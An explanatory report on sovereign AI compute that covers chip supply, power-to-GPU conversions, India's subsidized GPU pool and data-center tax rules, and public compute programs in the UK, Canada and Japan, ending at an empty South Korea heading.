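# Sovereign AI compute and cross-border data-center deals

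## What sovereign AI compute is and why states want it

Sovereign AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence over which a state has some real control, through where the machines are, who owns or runs them, or which laws apply to them. Some governments buy chips for a national computing center, others pay for researchers' time on privately owned machines, and some invite foreign companies to build data centers in their country. Hardly any can do this alone, because American companies design most of the chips and the US government controls exports of the most advanced ones. A government that wants many of these advanced chips therefore usually needs an agreement with American firms and the US government's consent.

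### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for video game graphics. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia, a Californian company, sold about half of them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD do not manufacture their own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using fast memory from two South Korean companies and one American one. The most complex machines in the process come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain in China and accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025. No country, including the United States, has the whole supply chain at home.

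Chips are used in groups. Nvidia's current large systems hold 72 GPUs in one rack, and a cluster is a set of racks on a network fast enough to share a single computation. A data-center campus is a site with one or more halls of racks, plus their cooling plant and electrical substations. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

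Training builds a model in one long computation. For weeks, thousands of chips adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The chips constantly exchange results, which favors one large, tightly connected cluster. Inference is running the finished model for users. It consists of many separate requests, so an operator can spread it over smaller sites and older chips. The difference matters a lot to a government with a limited budget. Inference capacity lets a country's hospitals and ministries use AI on domestic machines, but somebody still has to build the model. Training capacity also ages quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that a developer trained on it.

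### Kinds of control

*Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) argues that sovereignty has at least seven dimensions, although sellers tend to treat it as something a customer either has or lacks. A buyer who asks for sovereign compute may want encrypted storage under the buyer's own keys, a facility with no internet connection, or legal immunity from a foreign government. Academic writers use broader categories. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines how much AI compute is located in a country, who owns the data centers by nationality, and which countries the chip suppliers come from.

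In cross-border deals, it helps to distinguish six things: where the hardware is located, who owns it, who operates it, which countries' laws apply to it, who supplies the chips, software and spare parts, and who owns the models that run on it.

Suppose a mid-sized country hosts a 200-megawatt data center. The government provided the land and the grid connection, and a domestic telecom company owns the building. An American cloud company owns the chips, runs them with its own staff, and rents most of them to an American AI developer. The developer uses them to serve its models to customers across the region.

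This country controls the location, so its officials can tax the site, inspect it and, in the extreme, cut off its electricity. Its ownership is partial, covering the halls but not the chips, which usually cost more. The cloud company controls operation. Its administrators decide whose jobs run, and an official inspecting the racks could not tell a local hospital's query from a foreign customer's. Two legal systems overlap, because the host's data-protection rules apply on its territory, while US law applies to the American company abroad and the export license's conditions apply to the chips wherever they are. All supply, including replacement GPUs and software updates, comes from outside the country. The models are also foreign-owned, and although their weights may be stored on disks in the hall, the developer holds the keys.

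If the telecom company also buys the chips and hires its own staff to run them, the country can reserve chip-hours for its universities or its army, but it still depends on the same supplier for repairs and on the same license. If the government instead rents machines in a neighboring country, where its own engineers run a model they trained themselves, it controls the model and much of the operation, but the machines are outside its territory.

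Real countries show similar mismatches. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared where firms in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam's companies occupy one position, and activity in Vietnam accounts for four. They stress that neither headquarters nor production alone establishes government control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets a stricter test by equating sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions. The first version of the imaginary country fails that test despite having 200 megawatts on its own soil.

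### From megawatts to chips

Governments and companies announce some deals in chips and others in megawatts, so comparing them requires converting between the two units. Epoch AI estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, but power is also needed for the ordinary processors, memory and switches in the same rack, more switches and storage outside it, and cooling.

The simplest way to estimate the first part is to divide a rack's total power by its 72 GPUs. *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, by the technical blogger Manish AI, gives 142 kilowatts (kW) per rack for Nvidia's GB300 system. AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers* gives 132 to 140 kW, with peaks up to 155. That is about 2 kW per GPU. For Vera Rubin, the GB300's successor, now in full production, Manish AI gives 187 to 227 kW per rack, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU.

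To estimate site power, Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the servers, based on the reference design of an older Nvidia system. It then adds about 40% for cooling and other site overhead at peak, the average of two industry estimates. A GB300 chip therefore needs about 3.1 kW of site power (142 ÷ 72 × 1.14 × 1.4), and a Vera Rubin chip needs 4.1 to 5.0 kW.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's own ratio |
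|---|---|---|---|
| Site power per GPU | 3.1 kW | 4.1–5.0 kW | 2.5 kW |
| 35,000 GPUs need | 110 MW | 145–176 MW | 88 MW |
| 200 MW runs | 64,000 GPUs | 40,000–48,000 GPUs | 80,000 GPUs |
| 1 GW runs | 318,000 GPUs | 199,000–241,000 GPUs | 400,000 GPUs |

The last column uses NVIDIA's specification of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site built to the company's own design, in a configuration it calls MaxLPS. That is 2.5 kW per GPU for the whole site, which is less than Manish AI's lower figure for the rack alone, without cooling. Either Manish AI's rack figures are too high or NVIDIA assumes racks that run below their maximum power. A government planning for peak load would be safer using the middle column.

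A gigawatt, then, can power roughly 200,000 to 400,000 current chips. The estimate varies noticeably with the assumption about cooling alone. Epoch AI puts the overhead of AI data centers at 20 to 50%, and at 20% the power needed per chip falls by a seventh. Vera Rubin can use warmer cooling water than its predecessor, which should push new sites toward the low end of that range. Some announcements may also give the power of only the computing equipment, and others that of the whole site. On average, these data centers draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity.

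### Where the capacity stands

The two best recent counts give very different pictures, because one counts places and the other counts chips.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute checked the customer websites of nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, to see which of their cloud regions (clusters of large interconnected data centers) offer AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that 132 of 225 regions did, in 33 countries. Customers could rent chips suited to training in 24 of those countries, and only chips for inference in the other nine. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Oxford group calls the countries with training capacity the Compute North and those with only inference capacity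 the Compute South, a distinction Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins make in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Most of the world's countries have neither, and the group calls them a Compute Desert.

The operators come from fewer places than the hubs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that US companies operate 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that US chipmakers supply over 95% of the accelerators in the Oxford data, and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. If sovereignty requires a domestic operator on domestic soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify.

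The method records whether a type of chip is available at a location but not how many there are, a limitation acknowledged in *The geography of AI compute*, which presents a working paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on the same technique. One region in Brazil therefore counts as much as one in Virginia. The method also leaves out private clusters and, as the Oxford researchers acknowledge, smaller local cloud companies that may matter in their home markets.

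Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18%. The United States has a fifth of the Oxford hubs but nearly three quarters of that compute. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by 何 (2026), adds that the US share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China's share would be about 18% if measured by number of chips, because it relies on less powerful chips. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's separate estimate of those has a very wide range, but its median would amount to about a third of China's total, so the Chinese figure is less certain than the American one.

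The location of a data center does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most developers of frontier models rent the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can reach many large clusters over a network from anywhere. A new data center can therefore raise the share of the world's compute located in a country without increasing what that country's own researchers can run.

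### Why governments want it

Security of supply is the motive closest to the word "sovereign". Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) finds that governments worldwide are investing heavily to avoid depending too much on foreign AI providers. They have seen from export controls and sanctions that another government can cut off their access. A shortage can have the same effect, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the AI buildout in 2026. Domestic hardware protects a country fairly well if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service. It offers much less protection against the government of the country that designs the chips, because the next generation has to come from the same place.

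Industrial policy goals require less control. *The geography of AI compute* lists local employment, investment and a stronger innovation base among the attractions of hosting data centers, and a country can get some of these just by having the data centers on its territory. Domestic ownership matters for keeping the profits at home. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that Canada goes further, presenting domestic infrastructure as the only way for the country to remain competitive and independent. Whether such spending pays for itself is disputed.

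Language and culture are also common reasons, especially in countries whose languages make up little of the text used to train the leading models. The concern is reasonable, but it is more about models than data centers. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) counts autonomy in adapting models as part of sovereign AI, alongside data and compute. A government that has the texts and the engineers can adapt an existing model on rented chips abroad.

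The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, names military and strategic communications among the critical uses that public compute can serve. For defense, a state will want its own operators to run the machines under its own law, and it will find foreign ownership hard to accept. It may not need many machines, since a ministry that runs finished models on secret data needs capacity for inference, not a frontier training cluster.

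The remaining motive is bargaining power. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country's AI rules carry little weight if it has no compute to fall back on, because whoever controls the machines can disregard the rules when it matters most. It recommends a deliberately small amount of pooled capacity, enough to make dependence reversible. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, calls for more, arguing that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict a continent's access if it had a meaningful share of the world's compute. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford group has compared future compute producers with oil states. I think the comparison overstates the power of most chip buyers, because oil keeps in the ground, while a chip drops out of frontier training after about four years and its seller then decides about the replacement.

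### Who takes part in a deal

The host government contributes land, permits, electricity, often money, and diplomatic assurances about how the chips will be handled at the site. It usually works through a national champion, a large domestic company with close ties to the state, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain. The champion raises capital and holds the local ownership stake. Nvidia or another chip seller supplies the chips, the software that runs them and, when chips are scarce, a place in the order queue. A cloud operator, often one of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), provides the engineers and security practices needed to run tens of thousands of chips.

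A data center also needs an anchor tenant, a customer that signs a long contract for much of the capacity, often before the halls are built. Lenders rely on that contract when they finance the construction. AI developers are natural candidates because most of them rent their chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of AI chips, provides permission rather than money or equipment, and it can attach conditions that bind all the other parties. CNAS argues that the chip shortage has increased this American leverage. The host's position also depends on how many of the other roles one company fills. A hyperscaler can own the chips, operate them and be its own anchor tenant, while the host supplies the land and power and has little say over what runs on the machines.

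## India's subsidized chips and foreign-built data centers

The Indian government pays domestic companies to rent AI chips cheaply to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. It also offers tax relief to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. The subsidized pool holds about 38,000 chips, and a single planned foreign-built campus could hold several times as many.

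### From the budget to the chip-hour

In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion). Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an analysis that puts compute subsidies at over 40% of the budget.

The state draws up a list of approved private providers for this pool, a step Indian officials call empanelment, and helps pay for the hours that approved users consume rather than buying the chips itself. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY (2025), called for applications in August 2024 and received 19. It invited 13 bidders to present their plans, found ten technically fit, and opened only those ten price bids. Smaller firms had objected to the original terms, and according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, the ministry lowered the minimum turnover for bidders.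 Providers stay on the list for 36 months, with a possible extension of 12.

Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest quote, which officials call L1, becomes the program's rate for that type. These rates averaged ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, 42% below market prices, according to a 2025 government reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. The government covers up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that builders of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, get their compute free.

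Under the 2024 tender, IndiaAI, the ministry's unit that runs the program, pays for services that approved projects have used, up to the approved subsidy, Business Standard reported at the time. Chip owners therefore receive no subsidy for chips that sit idle.

To apply, a start-up needs recognition from the government's industry department, which excludes companies whose annual turnover has ever exceeded ₹1 billion. It also needs experience in AI and either ₹5 million in revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers with five or more citations each, or an equivalent record. Small businesses and government bodies can also apply.

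After registering, the applicant submits a project proposal with an estimate of the hardware it needs. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days, and a committee reviews larger ones. IndiaAI accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes the approved list on the 10th of the next, so approval of a larger project takes two to six weeks once registration is complete.

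### A start-up's bill

Suppose a start-up needs 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days to adapt a speech model to several Indian languages. That is 23,040 GPU-hours, so the request goes to the committee. The lowest bid for an H100 was around ₹140 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the global rate at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or up to ₹259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

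| | Per GPU-hour | 23,040 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Global rate, upper end | ₹259 | ₹5.97 million ($69,000) |
| Lowest bid, no subsidy | ₹140 | ₹3.23 million ($37,000) |
| Lowest bid, 40% subsidy | ₹84 | ₹1.94 million ($22,000) |
| Approved foundation model | ₹0 | ₹0 |

The start-up pays a third of the global rate, and about two thirds of the saving comes from the low bids rather than the subsidy. The government usually advertises a price of ₹65 an hour. That is close to 60% of the average bid across all chip types, including cheaper ones, so H100s are likely to cost more.

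Providers agreed to rates well below what they could charge elsewhere, in return for customers the government was supposed to send them.

### Idle chips and waiting customers

The ten companies in the first round offered 18,693 GPUs, against a target of 10,000 for the whole mission. These included 12,896 H100s, 1,480 of the newer H200s, and some AMD chips. Later rounds brought the total to 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 approved projects, compared with 46 from start-ups and small businesses.

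Use has lagged far behind supply. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research center in Bangalore, counted just over 300 users in February and 15,114 GPUs in use, about 40% of the pool. The paper suggests bureaucratic hurdles may be the reason. By August the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool, running continuously, could supply that many hours in about ten days.

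The August figure probably leaves out the foundation-model builders. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* listed ₹13.3 billion in allocated subsidies by May 2026. At the bid prices, that would pay in full for about 90 to 115 million GPU-hours, but even that would keep 38,000 chips busy for only three to four months.

One official conceded to Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government is likely to encourage providers to sell their spare hours at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. Under new terms for the latest round, which covers 10,000 new GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as applicants come forward. This moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to the taxpayer. Buying every hour at the old average price would cost the government about ₹50 billion before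 users paid their share, which is nearly half of the mission's budget.

The expansion is also late. In February, Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's promise of 20,000 more chips "in the coming weeks". Eight months later, the ministry was still running the bidding for half that number.

In the same month that officials complained of weak demand, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described companies that could not get GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, had money to spend, and suppliers had committed to deliver in three to six months. Both accounts can be true, because these companies mostly want to own their chips or reserve capacity for years, while the subsidized pool rents out hours to approved projects, many of them on a chip that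 Nvidia launched in 2022. Companies with more than ₹1 billion in turnover also cannot join the pool as start-ups.

### Models trained with public help

The clearest results are the models the mission has supported. The mission had selected 12 teams from more than 500 proposals by February 2026, and by August it was backing 20 model projects. Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released multilingual models. Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has released a video generator.

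The teams keep the intellectual property, but the state may get a little equity in return for the compute. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported a plan to acquire 1 to 2% of the company, which a funding round valued at $1.5 billion. A stake that small gives the government a share of any profits but hardly any say in what Sarvam does. The government's limited say became an issue in November 2026, when Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with subsidized chips owes the public an account of what it builds, but blame a policy that picks a few champions and neglects the industry around them.

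Sahdev objects to the subsidy itself. He argues that computing gets cheaper without the Indian government's help and that chips are nearly worthless within about eight years. He would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages, which he sees as the country's real advantage. The empty capacity supports his argument, but the October queue for chips weakens it, at least for now, because prices that fall over the long run don't help a company that has to wait half a year for delivery.

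### Foreign and private campuses

The mission's budget is small beside what companies have promised since late 2025. These are the figures the companies gave when they announced their plans:

| Company | Money | Power | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion, 2026–2030 | gigawatt-scale campus, Visakhapatnam | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | no figure | December 2025 |
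| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030 | no figure | December 2025 |
| Reliance | ₹10 trillion (about $110 billion) over seven years | several gigawatts planned at Jamnagar, the first 120 MW due in late 2026 | February 2026 |
| Tata, with OpenAI as tenant | no figure | 100 MW, with an option to reach 1 GW | February 2026 |

The sums are hard to compare because Amazon's covers all its Indian businesses, including shopping and deliveries, and Reliance's is a seven-year ambition that depends on raising the capital. Power capacity is a better basis for comparison. At 200,000 to 400,000 current chips per gigawatt, Google's campus alone could hold newer chips than the IndiaAI pool, and five to ten times as many.

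Much less capacity is already running. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) put India's cloud data-center capacity at around 1,280 megawatts in February, most of it presumably built for ordinary computing, and projected four to five times as much by 2030. It reported nearly $70 billion of data-center investment under way and another $90 billion that companies had only announced. In late November, Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) still described the combined $160 billion as a pipeline.

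### The tax holiday

Indian law can tax a foreign company on income that arises through property or a business connection in India. A cloud company that served European customers from servers in Mumbai therefore risked owing Indian tax on its European sales. The Finance Act of 2026 removed that risk until March 2047, subject to conditions.

The foreign company cannot own or operate any of the data center. It must buy the capacity from an Indian company, whose profits India taxes as usual, and sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, which also pays tax. The Indian operator can belong to the same group as its foreign customer, and if it does, the tax authorities accept a profit margin of 15% on costs without detailed checking. For example, a subsidiary that spends ₹100 on running the data center bills its parent ₹115 and pays tax on ₹15. The parent's income from customers abroad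 is exempt.

Indian operators feared that the tax holiday would favor their foreign rivals, but the IT minister said both would get equal treatment, *Centre assures equal tax treatment for domestic and foreign data centre players* reported. The opposition attacked the measure in parliament as a gift to large foreign companies. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman replied in March that it came with "structural conditionalities", according to Myind's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026).

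Parliament loosened those conditions within five months. The original law required the government to name each eligible foreign company and each eligible data center. PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) explains that the August bill dropped both requirements and let the Indian company lease the building instead of owning it. The president signed it on 17 August, and Corpseed's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) notes that the government can still add conditions by rule. Nasscom, the industry's lobby, had argued in Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) that the exemption should not become a way to impose demands on investment, capacity or sourcing. The change makes the process simpler for companies but reduces the government's bargaining power, because an official who has to approve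 each campus can ask for something in return, such as chip-hours for Indian universities.

### Chips and capital from the United States

Both the subsidized pool and the private campuses depend on American-designed chips. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reports that projects by Reliance, Sarvam, the engineering group Larsen & Toubro and the data-center company Yotta use Nvidia's chips. The government has said that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country".

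In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips India and most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In February 2026 India and the United States announced the outline of a trade deal and said they would significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data-center goods. India has also joined US-led partner groups on technology supply. None of these steps reserves chips for Indian buyers. The investor Rahul Agarwalla attributes the current waits for chips to demand outstripping supply, which a trade agreement does little to change.

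Most recently, in November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad. Outlook India raised the question of how it would affect the plans of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An Indian tax exemption would not protect them from an American tax. The tax would affect Reliance and Tata less, except where they rely on American tenants.

### What the Indian state controls

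In the subsidized pool, the government decides who gets chip-hours, for what purpose and at what price. Indian companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta own and run the machines under Indian law. The government's control is contractual and lasts only as long as it keeps paying and the providers stay on the list. Selling spare hours abroad would weaken that control further, because Indian laboratories could not use chips that foreign customers had booked. The ministry has ordered its own system for firmer control, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second), for a government data center in Delhi. That equals roughly a thousand H100s if the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which is a decent size for running models on government data but far too small for training a frontier model.

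At the foreign campuses, the Indian state controls the land, the grid connection and the taxes of the local operator. Because an Indian company must run the site, regulators can take the operator to an Indian court. This rule does not make them independent of the foreign customer, which may own that company, and the tax law reserves no capacity for Indian users.

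## Public compute programs in the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea

The British government pays for whole machines, which universities run and approved users can use for free, whereas India's government pays private companies for chip-hours. Canada has split its money between a public supercomputer, subsidies for small companies and private data centers. Japan's economy ministry helps domestic cloud companies buy their own chips, while South Korea's government pays for chips that domestic cloud companies house and run.

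### United Kingdom: free time on university machines

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost the government £225 million, or about $300 million (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). The University of Cambridge ran Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel chips. Both chip counts were the same in April 2026 as at launch, according to a minister's written answer to parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

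The first addition came in June 2026, when Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to Dawn with AMD chips and roughly six times Dawn's performance (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). By November, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed only Isambard-AI and Zenith as open to users.

The science ministry, DSIT (2026), has committed over £2 billion to public computing. Over £1 billion of that is to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million is for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh. AIRR is still far from that target. If Zenith has six times Dawn's computing power, and Dawn's chips are as powerful as Bristol's, AIRR has grown to about 1.8 times its launch size.

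The largest planned addition is another £750 million machine, which will combine standard AI chips with hardware specialized for inference. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited research organizations to host it, schedules a first phase for early 2028 and full service for the 2029–30 financial year, and specifies 20 to 30 megawatts of power. That could run 4,000 to 12,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at 2.5 to 5 kW each. To bring AIRR to twenty times its launch size, each new chip would have to match 10 to 30 of the original ones. A chip built only for inference may do so on some tasks, so whether AIRR grows that much will depend partly on how DSIT measures capacity. Rented machines could provide some of the remaining capacity. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a planned cloud contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years.

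Applicants go through a single portal, and the size of the request determines the route. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, first-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small companies up to 20,000, in both cases for use within three months. The work must be done in the UK and aim to benefit the country. For larger projects, the UK government's *AI open access call* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and closed in July 2026. The upper limit equals 160 chips running for a year, or 3% of the machine, which is generous for a university laboratory but too little to train a frontier model.

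### What British users have done with it

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's first stage for the government and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable". *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that 43 universities had run 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of users said their access had led to new innovations, products or services. The survey is weak evidence of value because people who receive free chip-hours have little reason to complain. Cambridge, Oxford and three London universities accounted for 82% of early use, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*.

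AIRR doesn't seem to have India's problem of idle chips. Its capacity met demand during the evaluation period, but the consultants saw the first signs of a shortage as the government began giving computing hours to start-ups through Sovereign AI, its £500 million venture fund.

A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. These estimates are hard to believe. Using 33 billion hours a year would take almost 4 million H100s running around the clock, about a fifth of all the AI chips that had shipped worldwide by late 2025. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet around 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but the two original AIRR machines could supply only 57 million. Ministers have good reason to expect growth, but this forecast is a poor basis for deciding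 how large a supercomputer to build.

In June 2026 a US export order led the American developer Anthropic to briefly withdraw two of its most advanced models from all customers, including British companies that had started to build on them. Cosine, a start-up that the Sovereign AI fund supports, is training an alternative, a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, which is the project closest to the idea of sovereignty. Covill (2026), in *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors*, reported in late November that Cosine was using Isambard-AI for the work. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among those helping to shape the model, according to Hazell, who works for the Bristol center that runs the machine. Cosine aimed to deliver it in late 2026. Its quality will matter as much as where Cosine trained it, since a bank is unlikely to switch to a much weaker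 model to protect itself against a rare event.

### The auditor's complaint

London Economics praised AIRR's speed, but the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, concluded that DSIT and the research funder UKRI had been too slow to replace ARCHER2, the country's ageing general research supercomputer in Edinburgh. Its report, *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), also found that they had lacked an overall computing strategy until recently. The auditors expected ARCHER2 to close 13 months before its successor starts. UKRI replied that it could limit the effect on researchers.

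The auditors also found that UKRI had no consistent way of monitoring how its facilities perform. When members of parliament raised this in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, partly accepted the criticism. He said UKRI measures publications, jobs and new companies but has not measured them the same way everywhere, and is moving to a single method. This would let parliament compare the results of an AIRR chip-hour in Bristol with those of other research spending.

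The House of Lords has since started its own inquiry. Its subjects include electricity costs, grid connections and investment risk, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

### Growth zones and private campuses

Most new British capacity will probably be private. By January 2026 the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, where it helps data-center developers get planning permission and grid connections. It says the zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland, will support more than 3,400 jobs, and in August it announced a £300 million investment there. Outside AIRR, the cloud company Nebius has pledged about £1.7 billion to expand its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. Nebius will choose the customers for this capacity, which could power around 21,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, several times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

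In September 2025 the UK government said that a zone in North East England could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom-of-information request that this figure was DSIT's estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no investor had committed the money, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026). EuropeanPowell advised on the group's critical report. Ten large data centers in the region already had planning permission six months before the government named the zone, and developers planned no others. The group also objects that ministers held no national public consultation on the policy, while businesses made up 79% of the organizations at ministerial meetings about data centers.

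### Canada: money in three parts

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy began with about C$2 billion (US$1.4 billion). The government set aside up to C$300 million to help small and medium-sized companies buy computing time, and up to C$700 million for data centers that industry and universities would build (Government of Canada, 2025). The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), also lists up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing.

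The subsidy has reached users first. By May 2026 the AI Compute Access Fund was supporting 44 companies, with projects that include earlier wildfire detection and drug discovery. The government chose them through a competition, partly on technical feasibility (Government of Canada, 2026). As in India, the companies rent computing time and the government owns no chips.

The largest public project is a supercomputer that must be located in Canada and owned by a Canadian organization. The government opened the call for proposals on April 15, 2026, and closed it on June 1. Universities, other post-secondary institutions and nonprofit organizations could apply, alone or as the head of a consortium. Digital Policy Alert's *ISED closes call for applications under the Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure* puts the funding at up to C$890 million over seven fiscal years, compared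 with the C$705 million the government had announced a year earlier. The winner will run the hardware and the data center, but a different organization may deal with researchers because the call did not include the separate "national service layer".

The program draws on money from the 2024 budget, so Canada needed over two years to get from funding to finished applications, about as long as Bristol took to get its machine running. None of the new supercomputer's chips can be in service yet, and Canadian researchers have gained nothing from the biggest part of the strategy.

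Under the private-sector part of its program, the Canadian government promised the Toronto AI model developer Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024. Cohere planned to spend it on capacity in a new Canadian data center that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, would operate.

### Japan: subsidies for domestic cloud companies

Japan's economy ministry, METI, classifies cloud computing as a critical supply under a 2022 economic security law. This allows it to subsidize domestic providers' investments in chips, covering up to half the cost for AI computing. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) for five companies, and a month later up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. The internet company Sakura Internet received the largest share, up to ¥50.1 billion toward a plan for around 10,000 GPUs. It had about 2,000 running that year. The companies own and operate the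 chips and sell computing time commercially, so the ministry has the most influence before it pays the subsidy.

Japan's public machine, ABCI 3.0, belongs to AIST, a national research institute under METI. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips at a site near Tokyo, all of which went into service in January 2025. Both companies and universities pay to use it. It has slightly more chips than Isambard-AI.

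A third program, GENIAC, pays for much of the computing that selected model developers need. METI and its funding agency NEDO started it in February 2024. They backed 10 projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third, which they announced in July 2025. Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, used first-round support to train PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters for Japanese and English. Some first-round teams trained on Google's cloud, which METI accepted in order to get domestic models sooner.

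### South Korea: a failed tender and a very large order

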